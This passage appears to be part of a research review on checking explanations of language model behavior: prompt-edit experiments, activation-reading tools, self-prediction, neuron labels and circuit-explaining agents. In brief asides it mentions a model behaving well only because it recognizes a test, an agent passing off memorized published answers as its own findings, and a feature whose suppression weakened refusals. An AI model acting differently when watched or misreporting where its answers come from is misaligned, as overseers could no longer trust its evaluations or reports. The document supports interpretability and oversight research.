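where *r* is a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" means rounding down. For randomNum(10, 2), *r* × 10 is always below 10, so rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma usually went through these steps correctly and then stated that the function returns values from 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies.

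The investigator suspected that the parameter names caused the mistake. "Max" and "min" suggest limits on the result, but in this function max is a multiplier and min is a number added at the end. When the investigator renamed them a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, a fall of 83 percentage points.

This one edit leaves several rival explanations standing. Any unfamiliar name might have made Gemma read the code more carefully, or only one of the two names might matter. The rest of the script might contribute to the mistake. Gemma might also have noticed that the names were misleading and avoided saying so to be agreeable. To exclude these rivals, the investigator needed further edits:

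| Edit | Replies with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both parameters to a and b | 3% |
| Rename both to multiplier and offset | 10% |
| Rename both to range and offset | 20% |
| Rename both to upper and lower | 57% |
| Rename only max, to a | 17% |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |

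The mistake remained common with the new names "upper" and "lower", so renaming prevents it only if the new names don't suggest limits. Removing the rest of the script made no clear difference. The comment helped little, so Gemma wasn't just missing information about the parameters.

The investigator's written report makes stronger claims than these results support. It lists as "refuted" the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs, but asking Gemma to point out bugs made the mistake half as frequent. The request may only have made Gemma check its work, in which case the idea is still wrong, but the experiment can't settle this. The report also describes the names as overriding Gemma's mathematical reasoning. The prompt edits show that the names matter, but not what happens inside the model when it reads them.

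The counts can be misleading because the answer to the fixed question is "no" both when a reply states the range correctly and when it never mentions the range. An edit that made Gemma skip the topic would therefore appear to fix the error, and only reading the replies can rule this out.

### From experiments to labeled claims

This example shows why Karvonen and colleagues use the measured outcomes rather than the written explanations as ground truth. Anyone can rerun an edit and count the replies, and the count doesn't depend on whether the investigator understood the behavior.

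They turn each investigation into up to four claims, two true and two false. Each claim describes a behavior, its original rate and one edit, and predicts that the edit will change the rate by at least 30 points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard those in between. Renaming the parameters to a and b gives a true claim. Showing the function by itself would give a false one, and asking for bugs would give none because it changed the rate by 43 points.

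The wide gap between the two labels reduces labeling errors caused by chance. If a behavior occurs half the time with either version of a prompt, the difference between two batches of 30 replies has a standard error of about 13 points. A change of 50 points is nearly four times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With batches of 10, as in the lighter version, the standard error is about 22 points, and more of the labels will be wrong.

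The false claims aren't easy to spot, because each one describes an edit that the investigator thought was worth trying. The model that describes the edits doesn't know their effects, so its wording can't reveal which claims are false.

### Tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders, all of which had helped investigators find planted behaviors. In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 reads a conversation and a claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It has only the conversation in the baseline condition, and can also use one of the tools up to five times in the others.

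The score is the *AUROC*, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma, including repetitions of the test with two other predictors:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
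|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved Gemini's predictions, and the two autoencoders made them considerably worse. The tools didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. More tool calls made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 repeatedly rewrite the instructions for each tool over one night.

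The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones, mostly toward predicting no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on the true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on the false ones, so the losses and gains roughly canceled out.

Results were mixed across individual cases. When a user asked for a small model to power a chatbot, Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The claim was that Gemma would stop recommending it if the prompt pointed out that a chatbot must answer in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions didn't mention the difference between models that can generate text and those that can't. Opus correctly concluded that the reminder would probably have no effect.

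In another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool described in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus became less confident that changing the default would matter, lowering its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32. However, changing the default eliminated the behavior.

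The descriptions almost never contained a causal statement. Of 479 claims whose edit had changed the behavior, a judge model found only three (0.6 percent) for which the descriptions explicitly stated that the edited part of the prompt caused the behavior. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior, but both were already in the conversation given to the predictor. Vaguer clues were more common, appearing for 47 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones, but adding them to the predictor's own estimate raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

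Karvonen and colleagues consider several possible reasons. Activations may not contain the causal relationship, in which case a tool would have to examine the model's weights or trace its circuits. Or they may contain it, but current tools don't extract it. The predictors may also need better instructions for using the tools. They also point out that the traces of a planted behavior often stand out because they are unrelated to the prompt. The cause of a natural behavior is often an ordinary part of the prompt, and a list of the concepts present can't show which one caused the behavior. This fits the Pando results, where the sparse autoencoder didn't help but gradients, which measure influence on the decision, did. The CHIVE test didn't include gradients.

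The predictors could read activations but not alter them. Altering the activations or the prompt would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The negative result therefore doesn't apply to tools that intervene in the model. It's unclear how high a score any tool could reach, because some edits may have effects that nobody can predict without trying them.

The test also favors reading the prompt because every true claim is about something that a prompt edit can change. In a commentary included in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the team's summary, one member calls the test fair but expects interpretability tools to be most useful where good edits are hard to design. For example, a model may have behaved well only because it recognized that it was being tested, and it is hard to write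 a dangerous scenario that looks real. Karvonen and colleagues treat the claims in their test as a checkable stand-in for such cases. Until interpretability tools do better on those claims, the team recommends treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive evidence.

### Training a model to predict itself

The same claims can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behavior, and the larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. The model reads the conversation, including its own reply, and answers yes or no when asked whether an edit to the prompt would change its behavior. Opus had investigated the smaller model, but the larger model had investigated itself, so its training data didn't depend on a stronger investigator.

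Both models improved substantially on claims from new investigations and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 when it read the same conversations. On a broader set that included behaviors with vague causes, they scored 0.015 and 0.033 higher than Opus.

They also improved on a task that the training hadn't covered. A user shares a post from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and adds a personal opinion. The model judges the poster's behavior, then predicts whether its verdict would have been different without the user's opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted a different verdict. After training, it predicted one in 82 percent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9 percent of the cases where it hadn't. The larger model never predicted a different verdict before training, and afterwards it predicted one in only 11 percent of the cases where the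 opinion had mattered.

Training a model to describe itself can also change the behavior it is supposed to describe. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model's explanations can track such changes. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B, they did so when at least 70 percent of the training labels matched the model's current behavior, but not when only 60 percent did. In one run, Karvonen and colleagues penalized any change in the model's ordinary replies, which kept the behavior almost the same but did not improve the predictions.

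### Privileged access

A model that predicts itself well may have *privileged access*, meaning that it can use information about its own internal state that an outside observer lacks. Or it may just have learned from the training data how it tends to behave, which another model could learn equally well. To tell these apart, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 claims about Qwen, and then trained both models on the same number of claims about Llama. If privileged access helped, each model should have predicted its own behavior better than the other model predicted it, but neither did.

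Other studies disagree about this. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to describe the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each description by how well it predicted where in a text the activation would be strong:

| Model that wrote the descriptions | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 49.7 |
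| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a larger relative | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.1 |

Llama explained its own behavior much better than the larger model or Qwen did, but Llama's predecessor explained it just as well. The advantage therefore seems to come from having activations similar to the target model's, which a different model can also have. Li and colleagues also found an advantage for self-explanation when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the same two models as in the CHIVE experiment, predicted the effect of removing a hint from a question. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs. The effect may be fragile, or a model may need more data on such varied behaviors before any inside information about itself helps.

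*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the largest advantage so far. It describes a version of Qwen3.6-27B with a separate "observer" role that answers questions about the model's own conduct, such as whether it lied. The observer's mean AUROC over five tests was 0.907, compared with 0.684 and 0.647 for two larger models trained on the same examples. But GLM-5.3, a model from another company, scored 0.828 by reading the conversations without that training. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the two larger models were poor at the task rather than because they lacked access to Qwen's internals.

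The study also used CHIVE to generate 4,520 questions about the effects of prompt edits. Training on these and on multiple-choice questions raised the observer's score from 0.719 to 0.823 when it reasoned in writing before answering. This was still lower than its score without written reasoning, though the researchers think much of the difference is due to the way it had to report its answers. All five tests had a fixed set of answers, so they don't show whether the observer could explain a behavior in its own words.

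In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) made three families of open models better at answering questions about their own behavior, but found no consistent sign that the improvement came from privileged access. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites an experiment in which models estimated their own sampling temperature no better than they estimated that of other models. Sampling temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is.

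A strong outside model reading the same conversation can usually explain the target model's behavior about as well as the target can, so choosing the target as the investigator has no reliable advantage.

### Explanations in a model's own words

Predicting the effect of an edit is useful only once someone has thought of the edit. Asking the target model why it did something would be more helpful if it answered correctly. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same two Qwen models to write the investigator's full report, including causes, supporting experiments and rejected alternatives. They then gave these explanations to five other models, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, and checked whether the explanations helped the models tell true claims from false ones.

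Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest readers and hurt the strongest, while those from the untrained models made no difference. The trained models had learned to name specific edits with confidence, but the edits were often wrong. Weak readers had fewer correct answers to lose. Strong readers could already judge most claims from the conversation, and the explanations sometimes led them to change a correct answer.

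Outside models have trouble with "why" questions too. Karvonen and colleagues showed Opus 4.8 the verdicts on the Reddit posts and asked why Qwen3-8B had reached them. Opus cited the user's opinion every time, including in the 150 cases where the opinion had made little or no difference. When the researchers asked instead whether the verdict would change without the opinion, Opus answered yes in 67 percent of the cases where it mattered and 12 percent of the others. Asking for a prediction therefore drew out information about the opinion's effect that asking for a reason didn't.

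A model's written reasoning can also point to the wrong cause. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 replies.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favorable conclusion. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked for yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to quit. Each model also explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar case that differed in one or two attributes, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

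(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictors are right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 86 percent with it, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent, so explanations helped for every model.

Depending on the model, 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. But it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

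The two studies differ in ways that could account for their results. A patient description has a handful of labeled attributes, and an explanation only has to identify which of them mattered. CHIVE uses long, messy conversations and selects for surprising behaviors, so it is likely to collect the cases that are hardest to explain. The strength of the readers may also matter. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their predictors were not the strongest available, and in the CHIVE experiment the readers hurt by explanations were the strongest ones.

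Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The replacements scored 28 to 33 percent, compared with 30 to 36 percent for the models' own explanations. The authors interpret this difference as evidence of privileged access. It was consistent across all five model families, but it was only 1.7 to 4.3 points, and explanations from outside models still provided most of the benefit.

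### When prompt edits mislead

An edit can change more than the suspected cause. In the randomNum example, the investigator tested whether "min" mattered by replacing it with "offset". This removed a misleading name but also added a helpful one, since "offset" describes what the parameter does. The report lists no version that keeps "max" and gives the other parameter a neutral name, so the two effects can't be separated. Karvonen and colleagues use a judge model to flag edits like this, and drop about one claim in ten as a result. The problem is especially likely with long prompts, because a model that rewrites one passage may accidentally alter another.

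Causes can also interact. Replacing only "max" reduced the mistake by 70 points, and replacing only "min" reduced it by 80, but replacing both reduced it by just 83. The mistake seems to require both names, so removing either one nearly eliminates it. An investigator that tried only one of these edits would have reported only half of the cause. Removing one cause at a time is also misleading when either is enough by itself, as in the vodka and Moscow example. The safest approach is to test every combination, but the number of prompts grows quickly. Two suspected causes require four versions of the prompt and five require 32, which means 960 replies at 30 per version.

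Explanations of rare behaviors are mostly impractical to test this way. A behavior that occurs in 1 percent of replies has only a 26 percent chance of appearing in a batch of 30. To show with reasonable confidence that an edit has brought it below that rate, an investigator would need about 300 replies without a single occurrence. CHIVE therefore skips behaviors with a rate below 30 percent. A behavior that occurs in 30 to 50 percent of replies can pass the screening, but no edit can lower its rate by the 50 points required for a claim to count as true. This is a serious gap, because developers may care a great deal about a harmful reply that comes up once in a thousand conversations.

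Some behaviors, like the change from Sarah to Anna, respond to almost any change in wording, so at least one of 15 edits will probably seem to work. The best protection is to repeat the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues have another agent redo each edit in its own words, working only from a description of the edit, and about 90 percent of the claims hold up. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) similarly notes that when models explain their own answers, both the answer and the explanation can vary between identical runs, so a single run can't show whether an explanation is faithful.

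The last problem is that Karvonen and colleagues keep only claims whose proposed cause a judge model rates as clearly concrete. For Gemma, requiring a concrete cause and balancing true and false claims cut the dataset from 4,433 claims to 1,637, and the checks for repeatability and for edits that change several things cut it to 1,294. The tools still provided no uplift on the full set of 4,433 claims, so the filters don't explain that result. But because of them, the final dataset contains mostly behaviors that a prompt edit can explain neatly. Such behaviors may also become rarer as models improve. The same 4,714 prompts left 1,497 usable claims for Qwen3-8B and 1,076 for Qwen3.5-397B, which the researchers attribute to stronger models having fewer behaviors with a concrete cause.

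## Testing explanations of a model's internal parts

To find out what happens inside the target model, which prompt edits can't reveal, an investigator has to know what the model's internal parts do. There are too many parts for people to examine, so researchers have had other models describe them. Checking these descriptions is much harder than getting them.

### Labeling neurons

A *neuron* is a single unit of a network, with one activation for each word the model reads. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. The method had three steps:

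1. GPT-4 reads passages along with a neuron's activations and writes a short label, such as "days of the week".
2. GPT-4 then receives only the label and some text, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each word.
3. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match.

The team labeled all 307,200 neurons. In a summary with the same title, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that people still wrote better ones. Scores improved when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised each label after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

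Even the highest-scoring labels were often wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they collected sentences with words the label covered and sentences with words the neuron had responded to. On average, a neuron responded to only 64 percent of the words its label covered, and the label covered only 50 percent of the words the neuron responded to. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

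Huang and colleagues explain how such labels could score so well. The original score used ten texts per neuron, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the five random texts mentions 2001. If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance of that is about 0.5 percent (1 − 0.999⁵).

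### Detecting labels that are too broad

Later work often scores labels by *detection*. A judge model uses the label to predict which texts in a mixed set activate the neuron or feature. Suppose it predicts activation for 90 percent of the texts that activate the feature and 40 percent of those that don't. Its accuracy is then 90 percent on the first group and 60 percent on the second. The average of the two, called *balanced accuracy*, is 0.75.

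The 40 percent false-alarm rate shows that the label is too broad. Balanced accuracy alone doesn't show this, because a label that is too narrow can also score 0.75, for example if the judge says yes to 60 percent of the activating texts and 10 percent of the others. Researchers should therefore report both rates.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, measure detection with the F1 score, which is more forgiving of broad labels. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the judge's yes answers that are correct and *R* is the share of activating texts it accepts. With equal numbers of activating and other texts, the three cases compare as follows:

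| Label | Yes to activating texts | Yes to other texts | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad | 90% | 40% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Too narrow | 60% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Fits every text | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Neither measure helps if the texts are too easy. The label "the years 2000 and 2001" would still score very well on random texts, since few of them mention 2001. A good test needs texts that fit the label but might not activate the feature.

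### What a part responds to and what it does

A label can perfectly predict when a neuron is active and still leave out how the neuron affects the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to periods. The same label would fit whether the neuron causes the model to start the next word with a capital letter or helps it count sentences.

Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons do what their labels suggest by copying activations from one prompt to another. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran such tests on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, replacing the activations of 1 to 100 percent of a layer's neurons at once.

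On most of the tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Only the labels about numbers did better. Choosing neurons by how closely their activations followed the relevant words worked far better, which shows that neurons that mattered did exist. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80 percent of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which a single neuron was enough to change the answer, so part of the problem may be that one neuron is too small a unit to explain.

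In 2025, Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed "output-centric" descriptions, which describe a feature by its effect on the model's output. An investigator can score a label similarly by amplifying the feature while the model writes and checking whether the text changes as the label suggests. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando did this with a feature their system had labeled as Spanish language and culture. Google's Gemma 2 normally continued "Hello, my name is" with "Michael" and mentioned the University of Iowa, but with the feature amplified, it wrote "Carlos" and mentioned the University of Costa Rica.

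The example supports the label, but it is a single feature with a striking effect. In the same study, suppressing a feature for hazardous content made Gemma less likely to refuse a dangerous request, but this too was demonstrated on one prompt. By default, the system ranks labels only by measures of when a feature is active, so a label can rank first without anyone having tested what the feature does.

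### From labels to experiments

A label written in one pass depends on the texts the labeling model happens to see, while an agent can choose its own inputs. In 2023, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues published FIND, a benchmark of functions whose correct descriptions are known in advance. An agent picks inputs, observes the outputs and describes the function. The descriptions tended to capture a function's overall behavior but miss local details. In 2024, a related group published MAIA, an agent that investigates parts of image models by generating and editing pictures and observing how the parts respond.

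Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built a similar system for language models. For each label, their agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and runs them through the target model. It scores the label on seven measures, including detection and the difference in activation between the two sets of prompts. The agent then looks at the weakest results and revises the label, up to four times.

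One feature was labeled "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The agent found that the feature responds to informal French and included this in its revised labels. The original label had still scored 0.89 on detection, which used only five activating texts and five others. One revised label had a perfect detection score, but prompts written to fit it activated the feature less than control prompts did. The detection score alone would have been misleading in both cases.

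Across all features, the researchers report how often a revised label ranked above the original:

| Model that wrote the labels | Features | A revised label came first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83.3% |

The figures don't establish the consistent improvement that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando see in them. Each original label was compared with four revisions, so if all five were equally good, a revision would come first 80 percent of the time by chance. Revisions came first about that often with Gemini and Claude, and much less often with GPT-4o mini. The 80 percent is only a rough baseline, because revisions of the same label resemble one another. Comparing the original with only the final revision would have been more informative.

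The evidence is better for the other half of the system, which searches for the relevant parts. The researchers applied it to a small model trained on Python code, in which most connections between neurons are set to zero. Earlier work had taken about a day of manual analysis to identify four neurons that help this model close quotation marks. The search found two of the four in under two minutes. It compares activations statistically across groups of prompts, so a language model's memory of the earlier paper can't explain the result. But the researchers chose the groups, two of which were strings in single quotes and strings in double quotes.

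Revising a label with GPT-4o mini costs about 34 times as much as writing it once, but still less than a cent per feature, so cost is no reason to leave labels untested.

Newer models may not always need labels. Willison (2026) describes work by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues in which frontier models, particularly GPT-6 Astra, read a model's raw weights as text, interpreted them and modified them. Willison got one of the examples to work with Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. If this also works on larger target models, an investigator could look for causes that activations don't reveal. Karvonen and colleagues raised this possibility after activation-reading tools failed to help in their tests.

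### An agent explains six published circuits

Behaviors usually depend on many parts working together, so explanations of single features are limited. A *circuit* is a group of parts that together carry out a task. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can explain the parts of circuits that human researchers had already analyzed.

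Most of these parts are *attention heads*, which look back at earlier words and copy information from them. In the best-known case, GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads detect that John appears twice, some steer attention away from John, and heads called "name movers" copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Human researchers had sorted the parts of each circuit into groups with a common function:

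| Task | Target model | Parts | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the drink | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Who receives the drink | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Name a year later than the one given | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 other parts | 2 |
| Complete an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Recall the color of an object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Recall which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

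The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, was told which parts belong to each circuit and had to work out what they do. It could see which words a head attends to and use the logit lens to translate the head's output into words. It could also use *activation patching*, which replaces a part's output with its output from another prompt and measures how the model's prediction changes. In each round, the agent interpreted the latest results, wrote several hypotheses and chose experiments to tell them apart, often writing new prompts for them. For example, to test whether a head works only for people, it tried a sentence in which a company sends a proposal to a client.

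The agent used 14.2 tool calls per part on average, in 4.5 rounds. Claude then sorted the parts into groups based on the descriptions. To score the results, the researchers had GPT-5 match each description with one of the published ones for that circuit, and they measured how well the groups agreed with the published groups.

For comparison, Claude also described each part in a single pass. It received the results of a standard set of experiments on ten prompts and could not request more. The descriptions from both methods often matched the published explanations, but not consistently. Although the agent ran its own experiments, it did no better overall than the single pass.

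The experiments may still have been useful. GPT-5 only had to choose the closest of two to seven published descriptions, so a vague description could earn as much credit as a precise one. For example, the agent concluded that one name mover head works for people but not for companies. Even if that is true, the agent gained no points for it. Haklay and colleagues also criticize comparing final answers because it ignores how the agent reached them. The agent often tested whether its explanation held for new kinds of sentences, which the single pass couldn't do.

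### Mistakes in the published answers

The agent may not have been wrong every time it disagreed with the published explanations. One head in Pythia-160M had been described as a "previous-token" head, which attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. The published description may still be right about the head's role in this task, but it is doubtful as a general description.

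The circuit for recalling objects in boxes has a similar problem. Its published explanation includes 40 "value fetcher" heads, which are supposed to find the correct object and copy it. On 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the correct object more than half the time, and one did so only 2 percent of the time. For another head, the logit lens showed a wrong object as the top prediction 66 percent of the time. A head can contribute without always attending to the correct object, but using one label for all 40 hides large differences between them.

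An agent that describes such parts accurately will lose points for disagreeing with the published answer. The researchers noticed these errors only because they investigated the disagreements. An agent that repeats a published mistake is marked correct, so nobody has a reason to check its answer.

### Remembering and guessing

An agent can also reproduce a published explanation without learning anything from its experiments. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, without tools, what it knew about the circuit in the Mary and John example. Claude named the original paper and listed the heads with their functions. Its list of name movers matched the published one exactly, but it added two wrong heads to the group that detects repeated names. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the explanation.

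This wasn't obvious from Claude's ordinary work. While analyzing the circuit, it never mentioned recognizing the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the paper's terms. The descriptions also contained errors, which an evaluator could easily have taken as evidence that Claude was working everything out for itself. Evaluators therefore have to test for memorization directly. Even a direct test can miss some of it, because a model that can't recall a paper on request may still have learned something from it.

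Guessing is harder to rule out. Claude did not recognize the circuit for objects in boxes and couldn't name its heads, but it still gave an outline close to the published explanation, in which the model links each object to its box, finds the box mentioned in the question and then retrieves the object. Almost any system that solves this task would have to do something similar. An investigator could therefore give a plausible account of a circuit from the task alone, much as models guessed the causes in the four case studies from descriptions of the behavior.

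### The noise test

To find out whether the agent relied on its experiments or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results it received for the Mary and John circuit:

1. They took the real result of each experiment, such as the probabilities that the logit lens assigned to different words.
2. They shuffled the numbers so that they no longer belonged to the right words.
3. They gave the agent a mixture, (1 − *α*) × real result + *α* × shuffled result, with *α* between 0 and 1.
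4. They measured how often its descriptions still matched the published ones.

The accuracy of both the agent and the single pass fell substantially once *α* rose above 0.7. Memory alone can't explain their performance, because an agent that worked purely from memory would do equally well at every value of *α*.

Accuracy hardly fell at lower noise levels. This could be a sign of memory, but the noise may also have left the pattern visible. Suppose a head promotes "Mary" with a probability of 0.9, and the shuffling moves that 0.9 to a random word. At *α* = 0.6, "Mary" still has a probability of about 0.36 and the random word about 0.54. The random word changes from prompt to prompt, while the correct name has a high probability on every one, so an agent can still find the pattern by looking at several prompts.

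The test also can't rule out a combination of the two, in which the agent remembers the right hypothesis and then keeps or drops it depending on the results. A better test would use a circuit that nobody had published when the agent's training data was collected. But the agent could still guess the answer unless the circuit also worked in an unexpected way.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

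Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that doesn't require a published answer. It is based on the idea that if two heads do the same job, swapping them should make little difference to the model.

An attention head has one set of weights that determines which words it attends to (the KQ weights) and another that determines what information it passes on (the OV weights). The researchers exchange the KQ weights of two heads and measure how much the model's predictions for the next word change. They then do the same with the OV weights. The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is the average of the two changes:

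dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV).

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and increases the more they differ. The researchers calculated the distance for every pair of heads in a circuit, using 40 example prompts.

They then computed a *silhouette score* for each way of sorting the heads into groups. For a single head, let *a* be its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*). If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The score for the whole grouping is the average over all heads:

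| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the drink, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Who receives the drink, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Complete an acronym | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Recall the color of an object | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Recall which object is in a box | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

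Both automated methods did better than random grouping and usually worse than the human researchers, though results varied a lot between runs. On acronyms, the best run of each method scored 0.30, while the published groups scored 0.16. In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the published ones, but there was no such relationship in the Pythia circuit.

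An investigator could use this measure to choose the best of several runs without knowing the right answer. But it evaluates only the groups, so the silhouette score doesn't change if an agent correctly groups all the name movers and then describes them wrongly. Two heads might also seem interchangeable because neither has much influence on the prompts used, or because other heads compensate for the swap. Even the published groups scored only between 0.02 and 0.21, which suggests either that heads don't fall neatly into groups or that swapping weights is a crude way to compare them.

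### Several explanations for one network

The difficulty so far has been checking whether an explanation is correct. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) question whether only one explanation can be correct. They trained tiny networks on logical functions so that they could list every possible explanation instead of relying on the first one they found.

One network learned XOR, which takes two inputs and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network can compute this in several ways. It could check whether at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are. Or it could check separately for "only the first input is 1" and "only the second input is 1", and give 1 if either is true. These are different explanations because only the first method includes a step that detects two 1s.

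Interpretability researchers search for such explanations in two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. They first looked for circuits by removing parts of the network and checking whether the rest could still compute XOR without errors. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, yet they found 85 circuits that could. They then looked for ways to interpret the activations of each circuit's neurons as logical steps, and found an average of 536 per circuit.

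They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if replacing their activations changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network. Stricter causal testing had exposed the weakness of GPT-4's neuron labels, but it didn't single out one explanation here.

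The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the networks' hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. No network had exactly one interpretation. Choosing the simplest didn't settle which was right, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that an entirely different interpretation should be rejected just because it includes one more neuron.

These numbers are large partly because the researchers count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations. If a network contains two working copies of a computation, both descriptions may be correct. The test for circuits is also lenient. It shows only that a circuit could compute XOR by itself, and the complete network might not use that circuit. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation has to account for all of the network's internal states and justify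 leaving any part out. They don't test whether these criteria would leave only one explanation.

Another reply is that tiny networks trained on one function are weak evidence about language models, which have to use their parts for many tasks at once. One of the paper's experiments supports this reply, since networks that learned several logical functions together had fewer explanations each, although the decline stopped after about four functions. Increasing a network's size has the opposite effect, however. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the small final section alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would.

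A related problem already occurs in large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists instability among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, because retraining one with a different random seed can produce different features. Two investigators could therefore describe the same target model in terms of different features, even if they agreed about everything else.

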